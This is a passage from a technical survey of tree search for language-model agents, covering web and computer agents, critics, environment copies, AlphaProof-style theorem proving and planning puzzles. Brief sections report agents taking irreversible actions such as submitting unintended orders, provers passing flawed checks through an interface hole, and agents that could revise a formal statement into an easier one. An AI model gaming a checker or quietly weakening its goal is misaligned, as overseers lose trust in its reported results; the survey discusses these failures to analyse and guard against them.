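Qian ran five search methods with and without PAC-CF on 100 Game of 24 puzzles, 99 Blocksworld problems and 99 tasks from GTA, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The methods were MCTS with UCT, LATS, Levin tree search, ToolChain\* and ToolTree, an MCTS method for choosing tools. The budget counts model requests per task. Each row averages the results of the five methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

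| Tasks | Budget | Change in score, in points | 95% confidence interval | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 100 | −1.0 | −2.6 to 0.6 | 11% |
| Game of 24 | 200 | −1.0 | −2.6 to 0.4 | 13% |
| Game of 24 | 300 | −1.6 | −3.0 to −0.4 | 13% |
| Game of 24 | 500 | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.6 | 13% |
| Blocksworld | 100 | +3.0 | 1.4 to 4.9 | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 200 | +2.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 6% |
| Blocksworld | 300 | +1.4 | −0.2 to 3.0 | 6% |
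| Blocksworld | 500 | +1.2 | −0.6 to 3.2 | 6% |
| GTA | 100 | +1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 10% |
| GTA | 200 | +1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 11% |
| GTA | 300 | +1.3 | 0.4 to 2.3 | 12% |
| GTA | 500 | +1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 13% |

The interval contains zero for the Game of 24 at the two smaller budgets and for Blocksworld at the two larger ones, so those changes could be due to chance. PAC-CF clearly improved results on GTA and on Blocksworld with small budgets, and clearly worsened them on the Game of 24 with large budgets. The decline is probably because a larger budget gives the original search time to try low-scoring branches, which the pruned search has dropped. The token figures include only tasks that both versions finished within the budget. Across all tasks, the average saving was 7% to 10%.

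Much of the improvement comes from ToolTree, which already pruned by keeping a fixed number of top-scoring candidates. Replacing that rule with PAC-CF raised ToolTree's average score by 4.4 points and cut its token use by about 24%, although its score on the Game of 24 fell by three points. For the other four methods, the average change in score went from +0.3 points at a budget of 100 to −0.9 at 500, while token use fell by 4% to 8%. Calibrated pruning thus clearly improves on keeping a fixed number of candidates, but for the other methods it mainly saves a little computation at a small loss of accuracy.

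With Ministral-3-14B, the average change for all five methods ranged from +0.1 to −0.6 points, and the savings ranged from 7% to 9%. On Blocksworld, where four of the five thresholds were above 80, PAC-CF saved at most 0.4% of the tokens and lost 0.4 points. As long as new tasks resemble the old ones, a poor evaluator mostly reduces the savings, because calibration makes the search prune less when scores are misleading.

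## Web and computer agents that search in a live environment

In a puzzle, a search can try a step and abandon it after a few model calls. When an agent shops on a website or repairs software, each edge of its search tree is a real click or command. To try a different branch, it has to return to an earlier page or restore an earlier state of the computer, which is sometimes impossible. Tree search has still raised success rates on test websites that researchers can reset. Where resetting is harder, the benefit is less certain, and several assumptions of the convergence theorems no longer hold.

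### Best-first search on copies of real websites

In 2023, LATS ran MCTS in WebShop, a simplified simulation of an online store. WebArena is more realistic, with 812 tasks on working versions of popular kinds of website, including a store, a forum and a code-sharing platform. VisualWebArena has another 910 tasks that require looking at images. People complete 78% of the WebArena tasks and 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks.

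Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, brought tree search to both benchmarks. Their best-first search repeats these steps:

1. It takes the highest-ranked page from the frontier, which is the list of pages it could visit next.
2. The value function gives that page a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score reaches a preset threshold, or if the search has now scored 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page found.
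4. Otherwise, the language model writes 20 suggestions for the next action. The search keeps the five most frequent ones and adds the pages they lead to to the frontier, unless the path has already reached its maximum length of five.

The value function is a language model that can read images. It receives the task and the screenshots along the path and reasons about them several times, and the search averages the results. The model has no access to the website's database, so it has to judge progress from what the pages show.

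A new page starts with its parent's score and gets its own only when the search visits it. Scoring all five new pages immediately would have required returning to the parent after each one, which is slow. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports that this agent backtracks by resetting to the root and repeating every action on the way to the page it wants.

| Benchmark and model | Success without search | Success with search |
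|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | about 15% | 19.2% |

On VisualWebArena, the agents in the table could take at most five actions. Letting GPT-4o take 30 actions without search raised its success rate only to 19.8%, so search helped more than the extra actions did. Search also used far more computation, with 20 suggestions for each page it expanded. Koh and colleagues found that the success rate kept rising as they allowed larger trees.

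*ExACT* (2024) compared four agents on VisualWebArena: one without search, the best-first search agent, one using ordinary MCTS, and one using its own version, R-MCTS, which also learns by reflecting on earlier attempts. It grouped the results by the number of steps a person would need.

| Task difficulty | No search | Best-first search | MCTS | R-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3 steps) | 42.4% | 45.9% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
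| Medium (4–9 steps) | 20.9% | 29.6% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Hard (10 or more steps) | 11.6% | 18.4% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

Search helped most on the longer tasks, where an agent can make more mistakes. MCTS did slightly better than best-first search on easy and medium tasks and slightly worse on hard ones. Having several models debate a page's score improved results further on medium and hard tasks. It slightly lowered them on easy tasks, because the debaters tried to avoid problems that did not exist.

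SWE-Search applies MCTS to software repair, using real bug reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Its value function returns a written comment with each score, and the agent uses the comments to revise its work. When there are several candidate repairs, different model agents generate arguments for them and another model selects one. As in LATS, the comments change later prompts, so the value estimates may never settle as convergence proofs require.

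### What the theorems assume and live environments deny

Each MCTS simulation begins at the root. A Go program can return there easily because it stores the position, and a test website can restore its starting state. But *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that MCTS is often unsuitable for environments whose intermediate states are hard to save and restore, such as a Docker container, a common kind of isolated workspace for software.

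The paper therefore tested two methods that never return to an earlier state. In one-step lookahead, the model proposes several next actions and a trained critic picks one for the agent to carry out. In trajectory selection, the agent makes several complete attempts and the critic picks one. Together, these methods doubled the success rate of a model with 72 billion parameters to 40.8% on SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real bug reports.

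An agent can also return to a page by replaying its earlier actions, as the WebArena agent does, but a live page may have changed. If each replayed action has a 95% chance of producing the same result, replaying four actions restores the intended page only 81% of the time. When replay fails, the search may add results from one page state to the averages for another.

The theorems also assume that a node describes the situation completely, but a web page shows only part of it. Suppose a store accepts orders from half of its customers and rejects orders from the other half because of an account setting that no page displays. The checkout page looks the same to everyone, but its true value is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Any score for that page is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of the two groups. Averaging more scores does not help, because each is based on the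 same incomplete information.

The remaining assumption is that trying an action has no consequences. This is a problem in a live environment because UCT tries every candidate action before comparing them, and the action that reveals the most about the hidden state may be one the agent cannot undo. For example, the agent could learn about the hidden state by clicking "Place order", but that could submit a real order.

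*Agent Alpha* (2026) presents an MCTS agent for general computer tasks and analyzes its regret. The agent's selection rule uses the highest values found along a path and allows for samples that depend on each other. The agent clearly outperformed earlier ones on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real computer environments. But a regret bound doesn't rule out harmful side effects, because regret counts only lost reward. If an agent deletes a user's file that the task doesn't need, it loses no reward, so the deletion adds no regret.

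### Where WebOperator's gains come from

WebOperator is a web agent designed for sites where some actions can't be undone. It uses best-first search with three suggested actions per page and a frontier of at most four actions, and it carries out an action only once the search selects it. Selection depends on the action's score, its type, and how far the search has progressed. The agent favors reversible actions early and postpones those that could permanently change the site. It also postpones ending the task until it has a result it is confident in.

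The table compares tree search agents that use GPT-4o on WebArena.

| Agent | Search rule | Budget in steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | best-first | 20 per search | 19.2% |
| Branch-n-Browse | best-first | 10 per subtask | 35.8% |
| WebPilot | MCTS | 10 per subtask | 37.2% |
| WebOperator | best-first | 5 in total | 24.4% |
| WebOperator | best-first | 10 in total | 42.7% |
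| WebOperator | best-first | 15 in total | 48.4% |
| WebOperator | best-first | 20 in total | 54.6% |

Dihan and colleagues describe the conditions as identical and credit the search design for the difference, but they copied the other agents' results from the original papers, which count budgets differently. A larger budget also improves results in two ways, by giving the agent more room to search and more time to finish. An agent with five steps cannot finish a ten-step task under any search rule. About 40% of the successful runs needed at least one backtrack, and fewer than 3% needed five or more.

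A better guide to the value of the tree is an ablation on 155 WebArena tasks, in which Dihan and colleagues added one component at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one suggestion per step | 74 | 47.7% |
| + offers only action types possible on the page | 76 | 49.0% |
| + rejects invalid actions before carrying them out | 83 | 53.5% |
| + several suggestions per step | 82 | 52.9% |
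| + merges duplicate suggestions | 84 | 54.2% |
| + varies the prompt to get different suggestions | 85 | 54.8% |
| + simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| + handling of permanent changes, and checkpoints | 80 | 51.6% |
| + selection rule described above | 91 | 58.7% |
| + checks the way back in a separate tab | 93 | 60.0% |

The components added before tree search accounted for 11 of the 19 tasks gained. They improved the proposal function, mostly by filtering out actions that could not work. Simple tree search then reduced the number of tasks solved by five, and the selection rule raised it by 11. The full tree search solved eight more tasks than the best version without a tree, but with only 155 tasks, this difference could still be partly due to chance.

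The results for individual sites also suggest caution. Success on the map site fell from 16 of 26 tasks to 12 when checkpoints and handling for permanent changes were added. The map site is read-only, so the handling for permanent changes cannot explain the drop. Either the checkpoints caused it or the results vary considerably from run to run.

WebOperator does not guarantee completeness, because its small frontier forces it to discard actions permanently. It also has no guarantee about when it stops. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that it can still end a task too early, even though the search postpones the decision to stop.

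### A submitted order

WebOperator calls an action destructive if it changes something that outlasts the current page, such as data on the server or the browser's login cookies. Scrolling and opening menus are safe. Suppose a user asks the agent to order a blue kettle for under $30. The agent has put a kettle in the cart and reached the checkout page, and its frontier contains the "Place order" button and a link to another kettle.

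Before each action, the agent uses a simple rule to check whether the action is possibly destructive. The rule flags pressing Enter and clicking any button, except buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It does not flag clicking links. The agent therefore flags "Place order" and looks at the other kettle first. That kettle costs $35, so the agent decides to go back and order the first one.

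To get back, the agent opens a separate browser tab and jumps to the nearest checkpoint on the path. A checkpoint is a page with its own address that looks the same after reloading. If the checkout page qualifies, the agent only needs to fill in the delivery form again. Before each step, it compares the page with a stored snapshot. If the price has changed, the comparison fails and the agent abandons the branch, leaving the main tab as it was. If everything matches, the agent moves the restored page to the main tab and clicks "Place order".

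After the click, the agent inspects the network traffic. Browsers generally use GET requests to fetch data and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests to change it. The order produces a POST request, which confirms that the action was destructive. The agent marks all earlier nodes as invalid and makes the confirmation page the new root. Otherwise, it might later return to a checkout page from before the order, even though the cart is now empty.

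The reset keeps the search from relying on outdated pages, but it doesn't reverse the purchase. If the kettle turns out to be the wrong color, the agent can look for a cancel button from its new root, but the store may not have one.

Both checks can flag safe actions and miss destructive ones. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first as destructive. The false alarms make the agent postpone useful actions. The 37% figure does not include destructive actions that both checks miss. For example, some sites log a user out or cancel a subscription when the user follows a link. The first check classifies links as safe, and the second does too if the link sends a GET request. Some sites also use POST for ordinary searches, which would make the agent discard its whole tree unnecessarily.

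If the checks wrongly classify an action as safe, the agent can also make the same change twice, because replaying a path repeats the actions in it. The separate tab protects the main tab, but both tabs use the same server. Dihan and colleagues regard the snapshot comparison as a reliable backup when the checks fail. It can stop a replay if the page looks different, but it cannot detect a change that the page doesn't show, and it comes too late to prevent the first change.

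After an agent causes damage, users depend on recovery tools such as undo and saved checkpoints. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 50 agent systems and collected 128 public reports of people using such tools. Only 19 reports described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rolling back to an earlier state fully succeeded in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in one of 27. People probably report failures more often than successes, so the true success rates may be higher. But none of the 26 coding agent programs offered a way to compensate for effects outside the system, such as automatically canceling an order. Some research systems do, although Hapuarachchi found no reports of their use outside benchmarks.

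### Critics that cannot judge unfinished work

Even when an agent can return to earlier states, the search needs scores to choose which one. *Probe-and-Resume* (Xu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on agents that type commands in a terminal and read the output. The MCTS configuration it tested did not significantly improve task success.

They traced this to the critic, the model that served as value function. When a task was unfinished, critics ranked possible continuations only modestly better than chance. Part of the reason was missing information, since a terminal shows the output of recent commands but not most of the computer's files and running programs. But giving critics access to the computer improved their rankings of unfinished work very little. Xu and colleagues conclude that a half-finished task often contains little evidence of whether it will succeed, even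 for a critic that can inspect everything.

This differs from the value error on math problems, where a PRM's scores became more reliable toward the end but still carried some information earlier. If the evidence needed for a good prediction doesn't exist yet, more access won't provide it.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines how early a task can be lost. The method runs the agent many times from the same point in an unfinished repair and measures how often it succeeds. The table shows three failed repairs of open-source software, with the step at which the success rate dropped and the step that judge models identified as the cause of the failure.

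| Project | Successful runs before the drop | After the drop | Step of the drop | Step blamed by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 9 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 6 | 17 (three judges), 49 (o3) |
| requests | 6 of 16 | 2 of 24 | 25 | 24 (two GPT-6 judges), 35 (GPT-5.5 and o3) |
| django | 7 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 11 | 11 (two GPT-6 judges), 16 (GPT-5.5), none (o3) |

In the matplotlib case, the action that lost the task was a harmless search for a file. The agent had wrongly decided that the bug was in a certain part of the code, and it never corrected this mistake. Three judges noticed the mistake only at step 17, when the agent stated its diagnosis. The newer GPT-6 judges did much better on the other two projects, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the critics and will shrink as models improve, though three cases are too few to show how much.

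Counting successful runs gives a much better value function than a critic's score, but it takes much more computation. Each node needs 32 runs carried through to the end, so scoring 20 nodes takes 640 runs. The estimate is still noisy, with a standard error of about eight percentage points for 9 successes out of 32. The method also needs a way to restore the starting point and a test that recognizes success, and an agent with a reliable test could simply return the first run that passes.

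Even an accurate critic can do harm by interrupting an agent in the middle of a task. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) gives a simple condition for when interruptions pay off. Let p be the probability that the agent would fail if left alone. Let r be the probability that an interruption rescues a failing run, and d the probability that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. Interrupting then rescues a share pr of all runs and ruins a share (1 − p)d, so it helps on balance only if

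$$p\,r>(1-p)\,d,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

If an interruption rescues a failing run with probability r = 0.3 and ruins a successful one with probability d = 0.2, interruptions help only when the agent would otherwise fail more than 40% of the time. For an agent that fails 20% of the time, interrupting every run would rescue 6% of runs and ruin 16%, so a better agent needs a more selective critic. Real systems often didn't meet the failure-rate condition, with losses of up to 26 percentage points.

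### Judging finished work on a copy of the machine

Xu and colleagues propose waiting to run the critic until the agent believes it has finished. The critic then gets a fork of the computer, which is a separate copy that starts from the same state, and a copy of the computer as it was before the task. It can read and change files and run programs on both copies, even in ways that would damage the original. If the critic rejects the result, the agent resumes work on its own machine.

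Suppose the task is to set up a web server that restarts automatically after a crash. The agent writes the configuration, sees the server running and declares the task done. A critic can't tell from the terminal output whether the restart works, but it can crash the server on the fork and watch what happens. If the forked server stays down, the agent can fix the configuration without its own server having crashed. The critic can also compare the copies from before and after to see whether the agent changed any unrelated files.

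This remedy addresses both causes of the critic's failure, because the fork reveals hidden state and a finished result provides evidence that unfinished work lacks. However, the critic no longer steers the search, so an agent that commits to a wrong idea at step 6 may work on it for 40 more steps before the critic tests the result. The design is also not a sound checker, since the critic is still a language model and may omit the decisive test.

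Other results also favor judging complete attempts. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments*, success kept rising throughout the tested range as the critic was given more finished attempts to choose from. One-step lookahead also helped, so scores for single steps can be useful. *Mid-Harness* (2026) reported a compatible result for terminal agents, finding that proposing more actions at each step helped little when the verifier was weak. Having the verifier compare two actions at a time worked best, and training it on a stronger model's judgments raised success further without changing the agent.

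Agent Alpha's success on OSWorld is compatible with the disappointing result for terminal agents. Xu and colleagues tested only one MCTS configuration, and the difference they found may be real even though it isn't statistically significant. The two results also come from different tasks and critics. Together, they suggest that whether MCTS helps depends heavily on how well a critic can evaluate an unfinished task.

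### Real copies and imagined outcomes

If an agent can copy its whole environment, it can explore each branch in a separate copy and keep only the one it wants. This restores the ability to reset and removes most consequences of the discarded branches. The main obstacle used to be the time and memory needed to copy a running machine. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced both with copy-on-write, in which all copies share the same memory and files at first and the system duplicates only the parts that one of them changes.

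Some agents already use stored copies of the environment as nodes. In *TreeFlex* (2026), each node holds a snapshot taken after a whole stretch of work, such as the state of a code repository. A language model reads short summaries of all branches and decides where to continue, replacing a formula like UCT. Convergence theorems don't cover this method, because nothing ensures that the model returns to a neglected branch.

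Copies work especially well when the environment supplies a good score. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested agents on 13 long research and engineering tasks where the agent can score its current solution. The method periodically splits the agent into several parallel runs, each of which inherits the files but starts with an empty chat history. After a fixed time, the agent continues from the highest-scoring run. With the same total computation, the average normalized score was 66% higher than for a single run and 44% higher than for best-of-N. The fresh chat history may explain part of the gain, because it frees each run from the ideas the agent was stuck on.

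An agent can copy its own computer but not the systems outside it, such as an online store's database, and it can't take back an email it has sent. For actions that affect those systems or can't be undone, it can instead use a language model to predict what would happen. WebDreamer, a web agent from 2024, has a model describe the likely result of each candidate action, scores the descriptions, and carries out the most promising action. According to Dihan and colleagues, another system, InferAct, uses a second model to simulate an agent's actions and warns the user before a risky one.

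Imagining an order costs no money, but it adds another source of error. Let s be the page that an action really leads to and ŝ the page that the model predicts. If V̂ is the value function's score and V* the true value, the total error satisfies

$$\left|\hat V(\hat s)-V^*(s)\right|\;\le\;\left|\hat V(\hat s)-V^*(\hat s)\right|+\left|V^*(\hat s)-V^*(s)\right|$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary value error. The second is the difference in true value between the imagined page and the real one. Suppose the model predicts that clicking "Continue" leads to an order review page, but the store charges the customer immediately. Even a perfect value function would give the imagined page a high score, and the agent would place an unintended order.

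Prediction errors also compound over several steps. If the model predicts each page correctly 90% of the time, it gets five pages in a row right only 59% of the time. After a wrong prediction, the search explores a website that doesn't exist. Running more simulations increases the search's confidence in its results for that imagined site but doesn't make the predictions more accurate. A real copy of the site has no such errors for anything it contains, so it makes sense to use copies wherever possible and predictions only for actions that affect the outside world. WebOperator could also use predictions to make its first check more precise, although Dihan and colleagues left them out to keep the check fast.

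### Comparison with agents that use no tree

Agents can do well on WebArena without tree search. In Dihan and colleagues' comparison, ScribeAgent scored 53.0%, second to WebOperator's 54.6%. ScribeAgent uses no tree, and its developers specialized it with data from real web workflows. AgentSymbiotic and AgentOccam, which also use no tree, scored 52.1% and 45.7%. All three did better than every tree search agent in the comparison except WebOperator. The underlying models differ, so these scores don't isolate the effect of search, but they show that improving the actions an agent proposes can help as much as tree search.

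GPT-4o, which most of these agents used, is now far behind the leading models. Current agents such as Claude Code and Codex generally work in a single loop of actions and observations, without an explicit search tree. Terminal-Bench-Science, a 2026 benchmark, tests such agents on 70 tasks from scientists' own work. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 30.0% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 22.4%, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code 21.4%. These percentages are lower than WebOperator's only because the tasks are far harder, so they don't show whether a tree would help.

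The older results give some reason to expect smaller gains for strong models. On VisualWebArena, search more than doubled Llama-3-70B's success rate but raised GPT-4o's by 40%. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes that search could correct, and by the condition for interruptions, a critic that steers it away from a good path also does more harm.

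## Theorem proving and puzzles with a sound checker

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, whereas agents that shop online or repair software usually depend on a fallible critic to judge the result. Misleading scores may keep a proof search in the wrong branches for days, but they can't make it return a wrong proof. The checker doesn't guarantee that the search will find a proof, or that the formal statement means what its author intended.

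### How AlphaProof searches

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof starts from a goal, the statement to prove. Each step applies a tactic, a command that either settles a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is finished when no goals remain. A small program called the kernel then checks the result.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean in the style of AlphaZero. AlphaProof learned by attempting millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Each node of its search tree holds open goals, and each edge is a tactic. Lean executes the tactics, so the search does not have to predict the state that follows. A network with 3 billion parameters serves as both proposal function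 and value function, and proposes six tactics at a time.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a small open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. One of its examples is the theorem that the product of two natural numbers n and m is zero exactly when n or m is zero. A single tactic can split each number into zero and nonzero cases, which leaves four goals. The prover must prove all four to prove the theorem.

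The tree therefore has OR nodes, where the search chooses among tactics and needs only one that works, and AND nodes, where every goal needs its own proof. Separate branches let the search keep a finished proof of one goal while it tries several approaches to another, but this works only if the goals are independent. For example, to show that 2 ≤ 5, a prover can look for a number x with 2 ≤ x and x ≤ 5. Both goals must use the same x, so they stay together in one node.

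The value function estimates how many steps are left. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the formulas for a similar search. At an OR node s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

$$\gamma^{\,k(a)-1}+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where k(a) is the estimated number of steps left, including a itself, and γ is 0.99. The second term is the exploration bonus from PUCT. At an AND node, the first term becomes 1 − γ^(k−1), which favors the goal that seems to need the most steps. If the four goals in the example need an estimated 1, 1, 2 and 9 steps, the node's own estimate is 9, and the search tends to work on the last goal first. If that goal turns out to be unprovable, the search has wasted little effort on the other three.

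The search also samples new tactics at a previously expanded node with N visits if the number of batches sampled there so far is at most C·N^α. With AlphaProof's settings of C = 0.01 and α = 0.6, this allows a second batch of six tactics after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800. Coverage can thus grow with the budget, unlike in a search that samples only once at each node.

### Learning from variants of the problem

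If ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can use test-time reinforcement learning to train on the problem it is trying to solve. A language model generates up to millions of variants of the problem, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them. It trains its network on the proofs it finds and continues until it solves the original problem or runs out of budget. Each variant starts with 125 simulations, and the number doubles after each failure.

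This training changes the proposal and value functions during the attempt, so a tactic that the network rarely proposed may become likely once that tactic has worked on easier variants.

The table shows the solve rates that Hubert and colleagues report in their supplement. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high school students, and the Putnam is one for undergraduates. The budgets are per problem. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

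| Problems | 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 12 TPU-hours, search only | 50 TPU-days, with learning | 500 TPU-days, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
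| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The budget grows 360,000-fold from the first column to the last. IMO algebra gains almost 28 percentage points, but combinatorics gains only nine. The third column adds learning and multiplies the budget by 100 at the same time, so the table can't show how much of the later progress comes from learning. In linear algebra, though, 360 times as much search raised the rate by only 0.2 points, so much of the 11-point gain that followed probably came from learning.

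Performance on geometry problems fell when learning began. The rates of 30% and 35% suggest a set of only about 20 problems, so the drop may be two problems. Still, a retrained network is not guaranteed to solve everything the old one could.

Results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad also varied by subject. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. The combined system earned full marks on these four problems but solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get nine hours in total.

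### What a sound checker guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, regardless of how the search found the proof. Even an arbitrarily bad value function therefore cannot make an accepted proof incorrect.

Wang and colleagues tested how much their prover depends on its value function by setting every estimate to zero. They used miniF2F, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem and 8,192 simulations per attempt. The prover solved 195 of 244 problems with the value function and 193 without it. On problems both versions solved, the proofs averaged 16.5 steps with the value function and 17.4 without it. The value function might matter more at smaller budgets, which this test did not cover.

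More search also can't make a result worse when the checker is sound, because the search can stop at the first proof that passes. In mathematical reasoning with learned scores, a larger search sometimes replaced a correct solution with a wrong one that scored higher. Even with a sound checker, though, more search may solve very few additional problems. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget from 512 to 8,192 simulations per attempt, the number of solved problems rose only from 188 to 195.

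The checker does not guarantee that the search will find a proof. In theory, a program could achieve completeness by listing all possible texts in order of length and having Lean check each one, since it would eventually reach any proof that exists. But this guarantee has no practical use, because with 50 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of length 100.

A general time limit is impossible even in theory. If a program could compute, for any statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, another program could determine whether the statement has a proof by checking every text up to that length. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can determine this for all statements. A bound like the one for Levin tree search wouldn't help a user decide when to stop either, since it depends on the probability the network assigns to a proof nobody has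 found yet.

A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that the statement is false, since it may be true but too hard for the prover. AlphaProof also looks for disproofs, and did so in half of its attempts during its main training. A disproof establishes that the statement is false, but Kurt Gödel showed that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof.

### Twelve wrong proofs

A theorem that assumes a sound checker applies only if the checker in use is sound. Kripner and Straka found that their prover produced 12 wrong proofs that passed the check during the search. The fault was in the search's interface, which applies one tactic at a time and did not pass the results to Lean's kernel. In the example they print, the theorem is true, but the proof doesn't establish it, and Lean rejects the proof when it checks the complete file.

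A search tries a huge number of candidates and keeps those that pass, so it is likely to find any hole in the checker. If the prover also trains on the accepted proofs, it may learn to use the hole more often.

The developers of the interface first repaired it by making it check the whole proof after each tactic. This stopped it from accepting wrong proofs, but when a proof split into two branches, it treated each branch as unfinished while checking the other, so it rejected correct proofs too. Kripner and Straka instead check only the part that each tactic adds, and then have Lean verify every finished proof as an ordinary file. Wang and colleagues also replay each proof from the beginning, because a tactic can postpone part of its work and make a goal look proved before it is.

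### The formal statement and the intended one

Lean checks whether a proof proves the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the question someone wanted to answer. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. If the formal version omits the word "positive", it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A prover could disprove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof.

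This happens in practice. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a proving agent on 236 research problems that a public collection of Lean statements listed as open. The agent settled eight of them, but it also found short disproofs of several incorrectly written statements. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked an assumption. Grigori Perelman had proved the real conjecture in the early 2000s, so the disproof had to mean the statement was wrong. People may take longer to notice such an error when the problem is still open.

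A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a prover can prove the conclusion without doing the intended mathematics.

When a problem asks for an answer, the formal statement needs to include a specific candidate before the prover starts. For example, Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). Lean can check a proof that (1, 1) is the complete answer. But if the formal statement only asked for a set containing exactly the right pairs, the prover could give "the set of all pairs that have the property", and Lean would accept it. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper quoted in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers and found the correct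 one for each problem that needed it. A wrong candidate could waste time, but it could not lead to an accepted proof.

People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Translation errors do less harm in training, because a proof of a mistranslated problem is still a valid proof to learn from.

Some agents can change the statement they are asked to prove. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to translate a recent mathematical paper into Lean. When the agent noticed an incorrect statement, it could revise the statement and continue. This saves work if a mathematician reviews the revision, but without a review the agent could end up proving something easier than intended. Moalla and colleagues' agent therefore has to pass a final check that compares its proof with the original statement.

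In software verification, the formal statement is a specification of what a program should do. A specification might require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order but not require the list to contain the original items. A useless program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

### Planning puzzles: checking plans or writing the rules

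In planning puzzles, too, a language model can suggest solutions and a program can check them. In LLM-Modulo, a framework that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model writes a complete plan and external programs look for errors. In Blocksworld, for example, a checker can report that step 3 picks up a block that has another block on top of it. The framework adds the error to the prompt, and the model tries again.

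If the checkers are sound and cover every requirement, each plan that LLM-Modulo returns is correct. But the framework isn't complete, because the model may never write a correct plan, however many error messages it receives. Some requirements, such as good style, have no sound checker. A language model can judge them, but the guarantee doesn't cover its judgment.

The same kind of check works with tree search. In a Blocksworld case study by Sharon, each node is a partial plan in everyday language, and an external simulator checks whether the plan reaches the goal. The language model can propose nonsense at any node without making the result unsound.

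In *Thought of Search*, the model writes the rules as code for an ordinary search program. If the code is correct, the search can be complete as well as sound, because the program works through every legal step instead of relying on the model to suggest the right one.

Suppose the code for the Game of 24 has a common bug and removes every copy of a number when a step uses one. From 4, 7, 8 and 8, the search computes 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 3, 8 and 8. It then computes 3 × 8 = 24, and the code deletes both eights. Only 24 is left, so the goal test passes and the search returns a wrong solution, even though the goal test contains no error. A separate program that compares the finished equation with the four original numbers would catch the mistake.

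A checker can't detect that the search code leaves out a legal step. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, which needs fractions. If the code allows a division only when the result is a whole number, the search goes through its entire tree and reports that there is no solution. The checker then has no answer to check, and the user might believe the report. To detect such errors, someone has to test the code on puzzles with known solutions, as Cao and colleagues do automatically, or prove the code correct.

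The language model can also have a smaller role. In SimPlan, the system in *What's the Plan?* (2024), planning software tracks the current situation and lists the legal actions, and the model only ranks them. If a search eventually tries every listed action, a bad ranking slows the search but can't make it miss a solution. This division made sense because models at the time were poor at working out which actions were legal.

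*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* compared two kinds of program that a model could write for a planning domain. One chooses the next action directly, and the other scores states to guide a search. Choosing directly was faster on simple problems, but searching solved more of the complex ones.

### Do provers still need a tree?

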